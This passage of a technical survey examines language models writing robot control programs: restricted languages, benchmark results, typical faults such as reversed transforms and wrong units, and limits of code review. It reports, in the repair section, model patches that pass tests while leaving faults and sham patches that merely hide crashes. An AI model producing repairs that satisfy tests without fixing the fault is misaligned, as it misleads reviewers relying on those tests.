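            return place_on("red cube", "green cube")
    return False

if not stack():
    go_home()
```

And here it is as a behavior tree:

```
Fallback                       (try each child until one succeeds)
├─ Sequence                    (run each child until one fails)
│  ├─ Retry, at most 3 times
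│  │  └─ Sequence
│  │     ├─ Grasp "red cube"
│  │     └─ IsHolding "red cube"
│  └─ PlaceOn "red cube", "green cube"
└─ GoHome
```

The two versions behave identically. There are 22 possible runs if we distinguish them only by whether each grasp, test and placement succeeds. A checker can go through all of them and confirm that the robot never tries to place the cube unless `is_holding` has just succeeded. It would also find seven runs in which the placement fails and the arm goes home, possibly still holding the cube.

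This particular Python program is as easy to check as the tree, but the next time the model writes Python, it could replace `range(3)` with an endless loop. If the tree language has no loop except a retry with a fixed limit, the model cannot write an endless loop in it, and the checker can analyse every tree in the same way.

A state machine describes the same task as a set of states, such as "grasping" and "placing", with arrows for the permitted changes between them. A checker can follow every arrow to find out whether the robot can reach "placing" without passing through "holding", or could circle between two states forever. These guarantees apply only while the skills come from an approved list. If the model may also write the code inside a leaf or a state, the checker has to analyze general Python again.

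A *domain-specific language* can add arithmetic and variables while keeping loops bounded. Ge and colleagues use a very small one for paths, in which the model can describe a curve with bounded arithmetic expressions. Their software computes the whole path and checks it against the arm's limits before the arm moves. Even when every program can be checked, the programs can still be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a system whose model wrote planning problems in a formal language. At least 99% had correct syntax, but in the hardest domain only 58% led to a plan that a validator accepted.

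The next option is Python limited to approved functions. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets models combine a fixed set of robot functions with ordinary calculations, branches and loops. The motion functions reject a target when the planner finds no way to reach it and stop a movement that persistently stalls. If a harness also blocks imports and the Python features that look up functions by name at run time, a checker can list every function a program might call. It cannot always determine how often, in what order or with what values the program will call them, so the functions have to check their own arguments during the run. Success rates still varied widely with the same interface and the same 25 tasks, from 2.7% to 73.3% of attempts across nine combinations of model and harness.

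The least restricted option gives the model a terminal. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) puts a coding agent on a simulated robot's computer and gives it a description of the robot's sensors and joint limits, documentation and a few example scripts. The agent works through ROS 2, the current version of ROS, which many robots use to connect cameras, arms and grippers. It saves camera images as files and writes its own programs to send movements to the robot's controllers. Because a program can write and start another, a checker can decide almost nothing about every such program beyond whether it is valid Python. Movements also no longer have to pass through a shared `move_to` function that compares each target with a permitted region, so that check has to move into the controller, or between the controller and the terminal.

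### What happens when high-level functions disappear

Fu and colleagues built CaP-X partly to measure how much a program's success depends on the functions people supply. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and fitting a nut over a peg, and ran 100 trials per task in each tier. The high-level functions locate an object, suggest a grasp or move the gripper to a pose. With the low-level functions, a program has to find the object's pixels, convert them to positions, choose among candidate grasps and calculate joint angles.

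| Tier | Functions | Information for the model |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact object positions from the simulator, one attempt |
| S2 | High-level | Positions estimated from camera images, one attempt |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | As in S2 |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | As in S2 |
| M1 | High-level | Printed output and errors after each attempt |
| M2 | High-level | As in M1, plus the new camera image |
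| M3 | High-level | As in M1, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | As in M3 |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, and programs that crashed explain only part of the fall. S2 removes the exact positions, S3 replaces high-level functions with low-level ones and adds examples, and S4 removes the examples. Since the examples helped almost every model, the drop from S2 to S3 probably understates how much the high-level functions contribute.

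In S4, no model's programs matched those written by people, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote those programs and could test and debug them first, while the models had one attempt. The gap is therefore between first drafts and finished programs, and is weaker evidence of how well the models could program if they could debug too.

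Feedback can make up for missing high-level functions. With Gemini 3 Pro, low-level functions plus feedback (M4) clearly beat high-level functions with one attempt (S2) and could match high-level functions with the same feedback (M3). Low-level functions also allow programs that would be impossible with a fixed high-level function. In the spill task, one program had a vision model point to the "brown spill", then used that point to outline it. If the pointing failed, the program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid".

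But a model with more freedom can also make more mistakes. In their work on real robots, Fu and colleagues supplied functions for converting between coordinate systems. When the models didn't have these functions, they almost always wrote their own and sometimes made mistakes. Supplying the conversions lets a reviewer check them once instead of in every program.

### The evidence on trees and state machines

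At first glance, the results in *RHO* are strong evidence against restricted program structures. On CaP-X's seven tasks, the frozen programs that its coding agents developed led to these results:

| Structure | Model | Simulator calls during development | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several files | GPT-5.5 | 1,776 | 70.0% |
| One file | GPT-5.5 | 1,462 | 63.9% |
| No required structure | Qwen3.6-27B | 209 | 35.0% |
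| Behavior tree | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 33.9% |
| State machine | Qwen3.6-27B | 62 | 18.1% |

The behavior trees came from a different model than the multi-file programs, and the agent that wrote them barely tested its work. Its run cost $124 in model fees, compared with $2,821 for the multi-file run. The 36-point gap between the two is therefore weak evidence about trees. The two GPT-5.5 runs share a model but only compare multi-file programs with single-file ones. Only the two Qwen runs compare a tree or state machine with a freer structure using the same model. The success rate was roughly half as high when the agent had to write a state machine, but the unrestricted run also used the simulator more than three times as often. The state-machine format may have made testing harder, or the agent may have stopped early.

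RHO also relied only on instructions in the prompt to enforce the use of trees and state machines. A builder who wants the guarantees of a restricted language needs an interpreter or checker that rejects any program outside that language.

Li and colleagues describe a system that gives a coding agent a *contract* listing the robot's skills and the permitted ways of combining them, and rejects any behavior tree that violates it. Adding templates for common combinations raised the number of tasks a locally run model completed from 30 to 50 out of 60. This shows that guidance within a restricted language can help a lot, but not that the same model would have done worse in Python.

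Small models can also learn a restricted language well. Li and colleagues describe BTGenBot-2, a one-billion-parameter model trained to write behavior trees as XML. The version with error recovery succeeded in 90.4% of 52 simulated tasks.

Speed is another reason to restrict the language. TypeFly, a drone system that Li and colleagues describe, uses a compact language called MiniSpec, which reduced response time by up to 62%. Its interpreter runs the plan as the model writes it. This suits a drone in flight, but a checker can then check only the lines written so far and cannot rule out a problem in later ones. A builder who needs the whole program checked first has to wait for the full plan and give up part of the time saved.

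How much a restriction lowers success depends heavily on the model. In a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, ready-made skills chosen for each task raised a weaker model's success on 100 changed LIBERO-PRO tasks from 11% to 63%. In a separate run, restricting the strongest model to the skills lowered its success from 92% to 61%. A skill library that suits today's model may therefore limit its successor, and the builder then has to weigh the easier audit against the additional failed tasks.

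### A strong model with a terminal

OpenRUA shows that a strong model can do well with hardly any supplied functions. Chu and colleagues' agent, using Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 99.0% of 700 trials on CaP-X's seven tasks without practising them first. ASPIRE had ready-made functions and practice runs but used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and it reached 81.0%. The human-written programs average 82.6% over all seven tasks. Fu and colleagues' figure of 88.5% leaves out re-stacking cubes, a task in which those programs succeeded only 47% of the time.

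The terminal alone does not explain this result. OpenRUA used a newer model than the earlier agents, and its agent could look again and change its code during a trial, while the human programs ran as written. When Chu and colleagues gave the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 the same terminal, it succeeded in 24.0% of trials on a set of longer LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 72.5% for Opus 5.

Access to force readings is not essential for the nut task, though it may have helped the agent of Chu and colleagues, who credit it for their agent's perfect score. Earlier agents succeeded in at most 9% of trials, but with the same functions as those agents, human programs reached 80% and ASPIRE, using Claude Opus 5.5, later reached 100%.

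This freedom creates a lot of work for an auditor. In 97% of the 700 trials, the agent wrote its own code for controlling the arm or gripper, producing 679 versions of code that a shared library would contain once. Such code caused some of the failures that Chu and colleagues analysed across their benchmarks. In one, the arm switched to a different solution for its joint angles, which sent the hand below the table. In another, the robot let go of an object before the arm had arrived. A shared `move_to` that returns only after the arm has stopped would prevent the second error in every program that uses it.

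All of OpenRUA's trials ran in simulation, and the simulated clock stopped while the model generated its response. The agents sometimes wrote their own force limits, but nothing guaranteed that a limit would be present or correct. Chu and colleagues conclude that a physical robot would need motion limits, collision checks and an emergency stop that do not depend on the agent's code.

### The code behind a function name

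A high-level function, such as `put_first_on_second` in *Code as Policies*, shortens the program but moves part of the audit into the function's own code. For example, Ge and colleagues' tools raised average success across four models and five simulated tasks to 53%, from 18% when the models commanded the fingertips directly. The largest gain came on a task that involves swapping blocks, where success rose from 0 to 19 of 20 trials. Without that task, the average gain falls from 35 to 20 percentage points. The tools for that task included a ready-made procedure for placing a block on a pad and pressing a button. This procedure already contained part of the solution, so a log of the model's calls contains little of that part.

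A function's description can also be wrong. CaP-X includes a low-level function, `plan_grasp`, that suggests where the gripper should grasp an object. According to its description, the function does not correct for the distance between the robot's hand and its fingertips, leaving that to the caller if necessary. But the code already makes this correction by moving every suggested grasp 12 centimetres forward, so a model that follows the description and adds its own would apply the shift twice. The usage example in tier S3 leaves the correction out, so a model that copies it avoids the error. Tier S4 has the misleading description but no example. An auditor who compares the program with the description would approve the faulty version.

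Functions can hide recovery logic too. In one of RHO's experiments, a language model controlled a simulated robot through tools that a coding agent had improved. The agent rewrote a perception tool to try alternative search terms and store object positions it had already verified. Together with the agent's other changes, this raised success on the hard tasks from 23.5% to 44.3% and reduced tool calls by 27%. But the tool returns a position without the number of failed searches, and a stored position can be out of date if the object has moved.

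The builder also has to choose which quantities a program can set. Li and colleagues cite GenCHiP, which let programs set how stiffly the arm resists contact. Together with better estimates of object positions, this more than tripled performance on one set of tasks that require precise contact. When stiffness is an explicit argument, a checker can also compare it with a limit, whereas a value fixed inside a function is visible only to someone who reads the function's code.

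An audit has to cover the approved functions as well as the generated program. For each function, it has to check the units, permitted ranges, time limits and what the function returns when it fails. The builder can test each function once and reuse the result for every program that calls it, until somebody changes the function. A function that contains a neural network also needs separate evidence of how often the network is wrong.

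## Common errors in robot programs written by language models

A robot program can fail even if every function it calls works as documented. The model may have left out a step, measured a position from the wrong origin or misunderstood the request. Newer models make far fewer geometry mistakes, which reviewers and automatic checks can find in the code. Many of their remaining failures happen when the robot has to hold an object or place it precisely, and the cause is often hard to see in the code.

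### Skipped steps

Fu and colleagues document a faulty version of the cube-stacking program. It came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the small model that they later trained on this task. Rewritten with the functions of the earlier example, its program was:

```python
gx, gy, gz, g_yaw = get_pose("green cube")
rx, ry, rz, r_yaw = get_pose("red cube")
move_to(gx, gy, gz + 0.05, g_yaw)    # 5 cm above the green cube's centre
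open_gripper()
```

The program never calls `close_gripper`, so the arm moves above the green cube and opens an empty gripper while the red cube stays on the table. Python reports no error, because every line is valid and the arm can reach the position. A reviewer can find the fault by noting what the gripper holds after each line.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote programs, a simulator ran them, and training made the model more likely to write programs like those that succeeded. During training, the programs received exact object positions, so that a correct program would not fail because of a poor camera estimate. On a real arm, which had to rely on its cameras, successful stacks rose from 3 to 19 of 25 attempts, and successful lifts of a cube rose from 6 to 21 of 25. In simulation with camera estimates, stacking success rose from 4% to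 44%, but even the human experts' program reached only 73%.

The trained model's program grasps the red cube before carrying it, but it still doesn't check whether the gripper caught the cube. It also sends the gripper to the height where the cube's centre should end up, which is right only if the fingers hold the cube at its centre. If they hold it 1 centimetre higher, the arm lowers the red cube 1 centimetre too far and presses it into the green one.

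Skipped steps also occur outside robotics. In *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025), a model had to write microcontroller code that runs an image classifier. One program it wrote compiled and read a colour sensor but never ran the classifier.

### Invented functions and absent objects

```python
grasp_object("red cube")             # no such function
tx, ty, tz, t_yaw = get_pose("tray") # there is no tray
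```

Python's parser accepts both lines. The program stops when it reaches the first one, wherever the arm is. If the gripper is holding an object, the arm may stay in mid-air with it. A checker can prevent this by comparing every call with the list of supplied functions. The effect of the second line depends on `get_pose`, which may report an error or return the position of whatever looks most like a tray.

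Incorrect documentation can lead a model to call a function that does not exist. CaP-X supplies a function called `segment_sam3_text_prompt`, but the usage example in its description calls `segment_sam3`, which CaP-X does not supply. If a model copies the example, its program stops at that line.

Invented names were common in early systems. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on writing programs for 16 errands, such as delivering a stapler. Its test, RoboEval, words each errand in five ways, and each model wrote 50 programs per wording. A simple simulator tracked where the robot was, what it held and who was in which room. The researchers sorted the failures into Python errors, impossible actions, and programs that ran but did not complete the errand.

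Invented places and objects made up 34% of the impossible actions for GPT-3.5, 68% for PaLM 2, 73% for CodeLlama and 81% for StarCoder. These are shares of one class of failure, so they do not give the chance that a program contains an invented name. Many of the other impossible actions came from losing track of the robot's state:

```python
go_to("supply room")
pick("stapler")
pick("tape")          # the robot can hold only one object
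```

A call can also be right for one robot and wrong for another. For example, a two-finger gripper has to close, while a vacuum gripper has to switch on its suction. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, moved code written for one simulated arm to other arms and grippers. When a 7B model wrote new programs with the old code as a reference, it succeeded in 17% of tasks on other arms and 22% with other grippers. The researchers' own system uses a database of each robot's capabilities to mark the lines that need changing, and the same model edits only those lines. This raised success to 73% on other arms and 83% with other grippers. The system also patches code during the run, but in a separate test, removing the database cut success from 83% to 22%.

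### Reversed transforms, mixed conventions and wrong units

A program converts camera measurements to positions relative to the robot's base with a matrix, here called `T`. A common mistake is to apply the conversion backwards:

```python
p_base = np.linalg.inv(T) @ p_camera     # should be T @ p_camera
```

Suppose the camera looks straight down from 1 metre above the table, half a metre in front of the base. It locates the centre of a cube 0.98 metres below itself and 0.1 metres further forward. The correct position is 0.6 metres in front of the base and 0.02 metres above the table. The reversed calculation puts it 0.4 metres behind the base, at the same height. A check on height alone would miss the error, and the arm might swing towards somebody standing behind it.

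Orientations cause similar trouble. A *quaternion* describes an orientation with four numbers, and software libraries disagree about their order. The motion functions in CaP-X expect w, x, y, z, while the Python library SciPy normally expects x, y, z, w:

```python
down = [0, 0, 1, 0]              # as w, x, y, z: gripper points down
R = Rotation.from_quat(down)     # read as x, y, z, w: gripper points up
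```

The numbers describe half a turn about a horizontal axis in the first order, but about the vertical axis in the second, which leaves the gripper pointing up. The same mistake can go unnoticed in other programs. Another program that Fu and colleagues print uses `[0, 1, 0, 0]` for "down". In the wrong order, those numbers still point the gripper down and only swap its two fingers, so the program would pass a test that only involves picking up cubes from above.

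Wrong units can also produce plausible movements:

```python
move_to(rx, ry, rz, r_yaw + 90)      # move_to expects radians
```

The intended rotation was a quarter turn, but 90 radians is 14 full turns plus 117 degrees, so the fingers end up 27 degrees off and may close on the cube's corners. A checker can catch this if the function accepts only values labelled as radians. Labels for coordinate frames and quaternion order would let it catch the two mistakes above.

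Fixed numbers are harder to check because they can work for the objects in the test but fail for others. The untrained model's offset of 5 centimetres is 1 centimetre too high for 4-centimetre cubes, so the red cube only drops a short distance. With 6-centimetre cubes, the same offset would push the red cube into the green one. Comments don't always help, because they can misdescribe the code. In another CaP-X program, the model labelled a filter for grasps "At least 60 degrees downward tilt", but the condition next to it accepts any approach steeper than 30 degrees below horizontal.

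Yuan, Zuo and colleagues measured how often models make geometry errors. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), they compared models on 42 simulated tasks, and most models attempted each task only once. The models could write their own code for positions and orientations. Reversed transforms, mixed quaternion conventions and similar errors affected these shares of the calculations they ran:

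| Model | Calculations with geometry errors |
|---|---|
| Earlier Qwen Flash and Plus models | 47.3% to 81.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | none |

Even an error rate of 8.2% matters when a task needs many calculations. If the errors were independent, ten calculations would include at least one error 57% of the time, compared with 7% of the time at an error rate of 0.7%.

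### Missing checks

```python
close_gripper()
move_to(gx, gy, target_z, g_yaw)     # is the cube in the gripper?
open_gripper()
```

If the red cube slips out of the gripper, the arm still moves to the green cube, opens the gripper and finishes without an error. The original stacking program has this fault too. A program could detect this by checking whether the fingers closed completely, which would mean they hold nothing, or by looking for the red cube again after the lift.

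If a program doesn't check whether an action succeeded, automatic repair may never start. *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (2024) describes a system that rewrites a program after a failure, but only if the robot's functions or a user report an error, and often neither reports a missed grasp.

Programs also need to check the values they receive. In one CaP-X run, the grasp planner suggested a position about 65 centimetres from the red cube, close to the robot's base, and the program used it. The model noticed the problem afterwards and added a check:

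```python
if np.linalg.norm(red_grasp_pos) < 0.2:              # the model's check
    red_grasp_pos = red_pos.copy()

if np.linalg.norm(red_grasp_pos - red_pos) > 0.1:    # a more general check
    red_grasp_pos = red_pos.copy()
```

The model's check rejects only positions within 20 centimetres of the base. A suggested grasp 40 centimetres from the base would pass, even if the cube were somewhere else. The second check measures the distance that matters, between the suggested grasp and the cube. When Fu and colleagues combined drafts from several models, the programs tended to include fallbacks from the start.

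### Misread instructions

A program can be free of technical faults and still do the wrong thing. Suppose somebody asks an office robot to see whether there is a stapler in the print room, then come back and tell them:

```python
go_to("print room")
found = is_in_room("stapler")
say("There is a stapler" if found else "There is no stapler")
```

When a robot is asked to come back with an answer, its program has to call `get_current_location` at the start and send the robot back there before it speaks. Across the models Hu and colleagues tested, this instruction failed most often. Some programs had the robot announce its answer in the wrong room, such as the print room, where the person couldn't hear it. Others sent the robot to an invented place, such as a kitchen that the request had not mentioned. Instructions that named the destination, such as "return to the mail room", did not cause this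 error.

Small changes in wording mattered as well. Replacing "ask" with "inquire" seemed to make some models less likely to call the function `ask`.

Hu and colleagues also tried filtering the programs. They ran each program five times in simulation, with people and objects in different places, and requested a new one if it crashed or attempted something impossible. This helped all five models. But filtering can't catch the print-room program, because that program doesn't crash or attempt anything impossible. Somebody has to compare the program with the request or write a test that checks where the robot speaks. If a model writes the test, it may misread the request in the same way.

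### What newer models still get wrong

Yuan and colleagues found that simple visual mistakes have become rarer. Earlier Qwen models made mistakes such as reading a zero as a nine or an upside-down cup as upright in 12% to 24% of their trials. Stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol made no such mistakes.

Precise pointing is still difficult. To find an object's position without a depth camera, a model has to mark the same point on it in two images:

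```python
p = triangulate(head_image, (412, 230), wrist_image, (198, 305))
```

If the two pixels show different points, the lines of sight do not meet and the function can reject the call. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the tested models, had 31.5% of its calls rejected for this reason. A reviewer cannot judge the pixel numbers without the images. Some recent models also choose poor grasps. GLM-5.3 Flash often failed to turn the wrist before grasping, and another language model judged 26% of its grasp poses to be wrong.

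Lyu and colleagues recorded where attempts went wrong in their 25 simulated tasks. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the robot was never confirmed to have reached the right place. In 77, it reached the place but was never confirmed to have control of the object, and in 122 it failed to complete a later step or undid it. Weaker models mostly failed to arrive. GPT-6 Astra failed to arrive in 8 of 75 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 13 or 17, depending on its harness. The other six models failed to arrive in 34 to 51.

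Failures later in the task, such as dropping or misplacing the object, have not declined as clearly. Astra had 12, but Opus 5 had 22 or 23, about as many as the weaker models' average of 24. Opus 5 reached the object more often, so it had more chances to fail afterwards. These figures show the stage at which a task failed but don't identify faults in the code, because a dropped object may result from a wrong number, a missing check or a slippery surface.

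### Faults that survive a repair

A model may be unable to fix a fault in robot software even after the fault has been found. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) gave three models one attempt at repairing each of 33 real defects in Nav2, an open-source navigation system for robots. The defects come from existing software rather than from model-written programs, and about half involve missing checks on input values. The models saw the relevant files and a description of the failure. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired 8 defects, Opus 5 10 and Fable 5 12, but these differences are too small to rank the models.

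Only one of the 99 patches failed to compile. Most of the others ran, but the robot still failed. Twelve of 18 patches passed when the test mainly checked whether the software kept running, compared with 18 of 81 when the test depended on what the robot did.

Even these figures may be too high, because the test accepts some patches that only hide a fault. Tuzikov wrote 11 such patches on purpose, and all 11 passed. In one, the defect was a setting that crashed the software if somebody changed it to zero. A simplified Python version of the sham repair would be:

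```python
def set_resample_interval(n):
    node.safe_interval = max(n, 1)   # nothing ever reads safe_interval
```

The software no longer crashes, but it ignores every new setting, including valid ones. The robot's path in the test did not reveal this. A reviewer could find it by searching for other uses of `safe_interval`. The test can also reject correct patches, because a patch must pass three runs in a row. One that works 90% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time.

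Some faults cause no failures until another fault is present. Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, inserted known faults into the navigation code of a simulated robot. In one example, the robot steers back towards its route too weakly, and the code lacks a line that slows it down in turns. The weak steering alone makes the robot fail 6 of 21 test drives. The missing line alone causes no failures, but together the two faults cause 16.

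Claude Opus 5.5 produced repairs that passed every test for 49 of 50 programs with two faults, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults. The request had asked for minimal fixes. Without that wording, 24 of 50 repairs removed both. More than half of the remaining faults were constants whose correct values were not in the documentation. If each speed limit, timeout and gain has a documented value, reviewers and software can compare it with the code.

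### What can reveal each fault

| Fault | Earliest reliable way to find it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | Parser | Finds nothing else in this table |
| Invented function or argument | Check against the list of primitives | The list and its descriptions must be correct |
| Reversed transform, mixed quaternion order, wrong unit | Type or frame check | Values need labels for frame, order and unit |
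| Skipped grasp, or a second pick while holding something | Careful reader | A simple rule can find many cases automatically |
| Missing check after a grasp | Careful reader | Simulation reveals it only if a grasp fails during the test |
| Misread instruction | Careful reader who has the original request | Simulation needs a test for the intended result |
| Absent object | Simulation without the object | A reader needs an up-to-date list of objects |
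| Fixed offset | Simulation with objects of different sizes | May work for every object in a narrow test |
| Wrong speed limit or gain | Simulation under varied conditions | Another fault may have to be present before it matters |
| Grip that fails on the real material | Physical run | Simulated friction and contact may differ from the real object |

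## What reading the program cannot settle

A program with none of these faults can still stack the cubes in one run and drop one in the next. The code determines the order of the calls, the conditions for each branch and any limits written into it. The rest depends on neural networks, planners and the physics of the objects, and how much depends on them varies widely between systems.

### The cube-stacking program, line by line

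The program's first line passes the words "red cube" to a detector, which determines which pixels match them. If a red tea tin stands beside the cube, the detector may pick the tin, and the program's text would be the same.

The position that comes back is an estimate. Suppose both cubes are 4 centimetres wide, and `get_pose` places the red one 1.2 centimetres too far left and the green one 1.2 centimetres too far right. The gripper then holds the red cube off-centre and releases it off-centre, and the two errors add up to 2.4 centimetres. The red cube's centre is now beyond the green cube's edge, so it falls. Either error alone would have left it standing. (This applies to errors along the fingers' surfaces. In the direction in which the fingers close, they push the cube to the middle.)

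`move_to` fixes where the fingertips end up but not how the arm gets there. A seven-joint arm can hold its fingertips at the same position and angle with its elbow in many different places, and the solver picks one. A reader who knows that a lamp stands next to the table can't tell from the program whether the elbow will hit it.

Whether `close_gripper` leads to a secure grasp depends on the coefficient of friction, μ, which the program does not contain. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold a weight of at most 2μN. A 100-gram cube weighs about 1 newton. Fingers that press with 2 newtons each can hold up to 2 newtons if μ is 0.5, but if the cube is wet and μ drops to 0.2, they can hold only 0.8 newtons and the cube slips.

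A reader can still be sure that the program tries to grasp the red cube before it moves to the green one, and that it does not retry the grasp.

### VoxPoser: code that states a preference

The stacking program at least names the points that the gripper should reach. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, had GPT-4 write code that leaves most of those points to a planner. For the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the model first splits the task into steps, such as grasping the handle and pulling it. For the first step, it then writes code in this style:

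```python
attract = get_empty_affordance_map()
handle = detect("top drawer handle")[0]
set_voxel_by_radius(attract, handle["position"], radius_cm=2, value=1)

avoid = get_empty_avoidance_map()
vase = detect("vase")[0]
set_voxel_by_radius(avoid, vase["position"], radius_cm=15, value=1)

execute(gripper, attract, avoid)
```

Each map divides the workspace into 100 × 100 × 100 cells and stores a number for each one. Software smooths the numbers so that attraction fades gradually with distance from the handle, and avoidance with distance from the vase. Other maps can set the hand's rotation, speed and gripper state at each place.

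The planner combines the two maps, giving attraction a weight of 2 and avoidance a weight of 1, and searches for a sequence of cells with good scores. The robot carries out only the first step of this path before the planner makes a new one from the latest camera data, five times a second. The same code recalculates the maps from the objects' current positions, without the model rewriting it.

The planner therefore treats "Watch out for the vase" as a preference that it can trade against progress. Suppose a cell close to the vase has an attraction of 0.9 and an avoidance of 0.5, giving it a score of 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3. A cell well away from the vase, with an attraction of 0.6 and no avoidance, scores 1.2, so the planner ranks the cell near the vase higher. The weights are in the planner's settings, so someone who reads only the generated code won't see them. The planner also considers only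 the path of the hand, so the elbow could knock over the vase while the hand stays clear.

The constant replanning that makes the path hard to predict also makes the robot more robust. In 50 trials on five real tasks, VoxPoser succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 24% for a version of Code as Policies that had only basic motion functions. When the researchers pushed the robot, moved objects or undid its progress, VoxPoser succeeded 70% of the time and Code as Policies never did. Most of VoxPoser's failures on the real robot came from perception, and the detector was less reliable for parts of objects than for whole ones.

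### Constraints and rewards

A later system from the same group appears stricter. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, had GPT-4o write constraints on numbered points that vision software had marked on the objects. A constraint for carrying a teapot might be:

```python
def stage2_path_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    """The teapot must stay upright."""
    spout, handle = keypoints[2], keypoints[4]
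    return abs(spout[2] - handle[2]) - 0.01    # satisfied at 0 or below
```

A reader can see that this rule has a gap, because if the teapot rolls sideways around the line from spout to handle, both points stay level while the tea runs out. But the code doesn't show whether point 2 is on the spout, or whether the tracking software will still follow that point when the arm blocks the camera's view.

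The solver can also violate a constraint that is worded with "must". In the implementation, it multiplies each violation by a large weight and adds the result to the quantity it minimizes when choosing a movement. Tipping the teapot is therefore heavily penalized but not forbidden, and the solver has only a limited time to find a better movement. The system checks the constraints again while the robot moves and returns to an earlier stage if one no longer holds, but the tea may already have spilled.

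The robots succeeded in 44.3% of 70 trials with constraints written by the model, and in 68.6% with constraints written by people. Even with the human-written constraints, nearly a third of the trials failed. The point tracker caused the largest share of errors, and the solver caused comparatively few.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) went further and had the code state only how to score a movement. GPT-4 chooses the terms and weights of a reward, which has the form

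reward = −(w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …).

For a four-legged robot that should sit, the errors might be the differences between its body's actual and desired height and tilt. An optimizer, MuJoCo MPC, tries movements in a physics simulation and picks the ones with the highest reward, so no line of the code determines which leg moves first. The method solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, while Code as Policies with a fixed set of skills solved 50%.

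A careful reader can notice when a reward lacks a term. When Yu and colleagues removed the step in which the model first describes the motion in words, its code for opening a drawer often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. Excessive movement is harder to foresee. The optimizer earned the reward with motions too fast and agile for real hardware, so the researchers added a term that favours steady motion before they used a real arm.

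An auditor of any of these three systems must also read the solver's code and settings to learn which requirements the solver enforces and which it only weighs against others.

### Asking a network, or instructing one

Some programs let a vision-language model choose the branch:

```python
if ask_vlm(camera(), "Are both ingredients in the oven?") == "yes":
    close_door("oven")
```

The program's text shows what happens after either answer, but not which answer the model will give. Gao, Zhou and colleagues consider such answers weak evidence in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). To answer, the model has to count, locate objects and judge whether one is inside another. Vision-language models have done these tasks badly, and they tend to report what a scene of that kind usually contains. Some of the tests cited are from 2024, and the strongest models now make far fewer simple visual mistakes.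 But the paper's other objection, that a bare "yes" gives nobody anything to check, still holds. If the program instead compared each ingredient's measured position with the oven walls, a reader could check the rule, and an investigator could compare the logged numbers with the image.

Those measurements usually come from networks too. Gao and colleagues point out that programs tend to use them without checking them, so errors accumulate from one call to the next.

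Programs can also pass a sentence to a VLA, as in `vla("pick up the alphabet soup")`, but the sentence may have little influence on which object the robot picks up. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO without the instructions, and it succeeded in 92.3% of trials, compared with 96.2% for a policy that received them. In most of these scenes, the starting picture is enough to identify the task. They also gave a trained copy of π0.5 an empty instruction, and it still put the alphabet soup in the basket.

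The instruction can affect what the robot does, since π0.5 reached some new goals on LIBERO-PRO once it received the matching one. But an auditor should use scenes where several tasks are possible to test whether changing the instruction changes the robot's behavior.

### From a complete program to a single sentence

At one end of the scale is a program that makes every decision itself. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, had coding agents write a library that calls no vision-language model or VLA when the robot runs. Even the perception is ordinary code. It removes the robot's own shape from the image, looks for pixels that differ from the table's colour, and calculates where the line of sight through the edge of an object meets the table:

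p = c + λd, with λ = (z₀ − c_z) / d_z.

Here c is the camera's position, d is the direction of the line of sight and z₀ is the height of the table. If the camera is 1 metre above a table at height zero and the direction is (0.3, 0, −1), λ is 1 and the point is 30 centimetres from the spot below the camera. A reader can check this calculation and see what it assumes. If the table is really 2 centimetres higher, the correct distance is 29.4 centimetres, so the program is off by 6 millimetres. Nobody could work out a neural detector's error this way.

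The programs succeeded in 70.2% of trials on 42 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 31.4% for the best competing system on the benchmark's leaderboard and 28.0% for the best VLA. But the programs depend on camera data, robot models and object shapes that the benchmark publishes, and on a real robot somebody would have to measure all of these. In the tasks designed to test generalization, success fell from 77.3% on standard layouts to 54.1% when the objects, room and table varied.

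Reading the code doesn't settle what the robot will do. In one comparison, the same program succeeded in 63% of episodes when it measured the scene itself and in 83% when the simulator supplied the exact state. Hu and colleagues attribute 62% of the failures to perception and contact, such as a dartboard misidentified as a headset or a shirt that slipped out of the gripper, and another 37% to the program's logic. In one of the logic failures, which a reviewer could have found by reading the code, a function stopped after a single push even though its own check had found that the cube was still turned the wrong way.

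The table runs from this extreme to the other, where the whole program is one instruction to a policy:

| The program contains | A reader can establish | Decided elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Its own measuring and decision code (Embodied Turing Machines) | Every rule, including how pixels become positions | Whether the measurements are accurate and the grip holds |
| Calls to a detector and to `move_to` (the stacking program) | Order, retries, and targets relative to the measured poses | Which object the detector finds, the arm's route, the grip |
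| Maps, constraints or rewards (VoxPoser, ReKep, Language to Rewards) | What the robot should aim for or avoid | The movement itself, and often how strictly a rule applies |
| A branch on a vision-language model's answer | The question and both branches | Which branch runs |
| Short instructions to a VLA, with checks between them | Order, wording and retries | Every movement within a step |
| `vla("tidy the table")` | The sentence | Which objects move, where they go and in what order |

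Many programs belong in several rows at once, so an auditor has to place each call separately.

### Skills that fail in a chain

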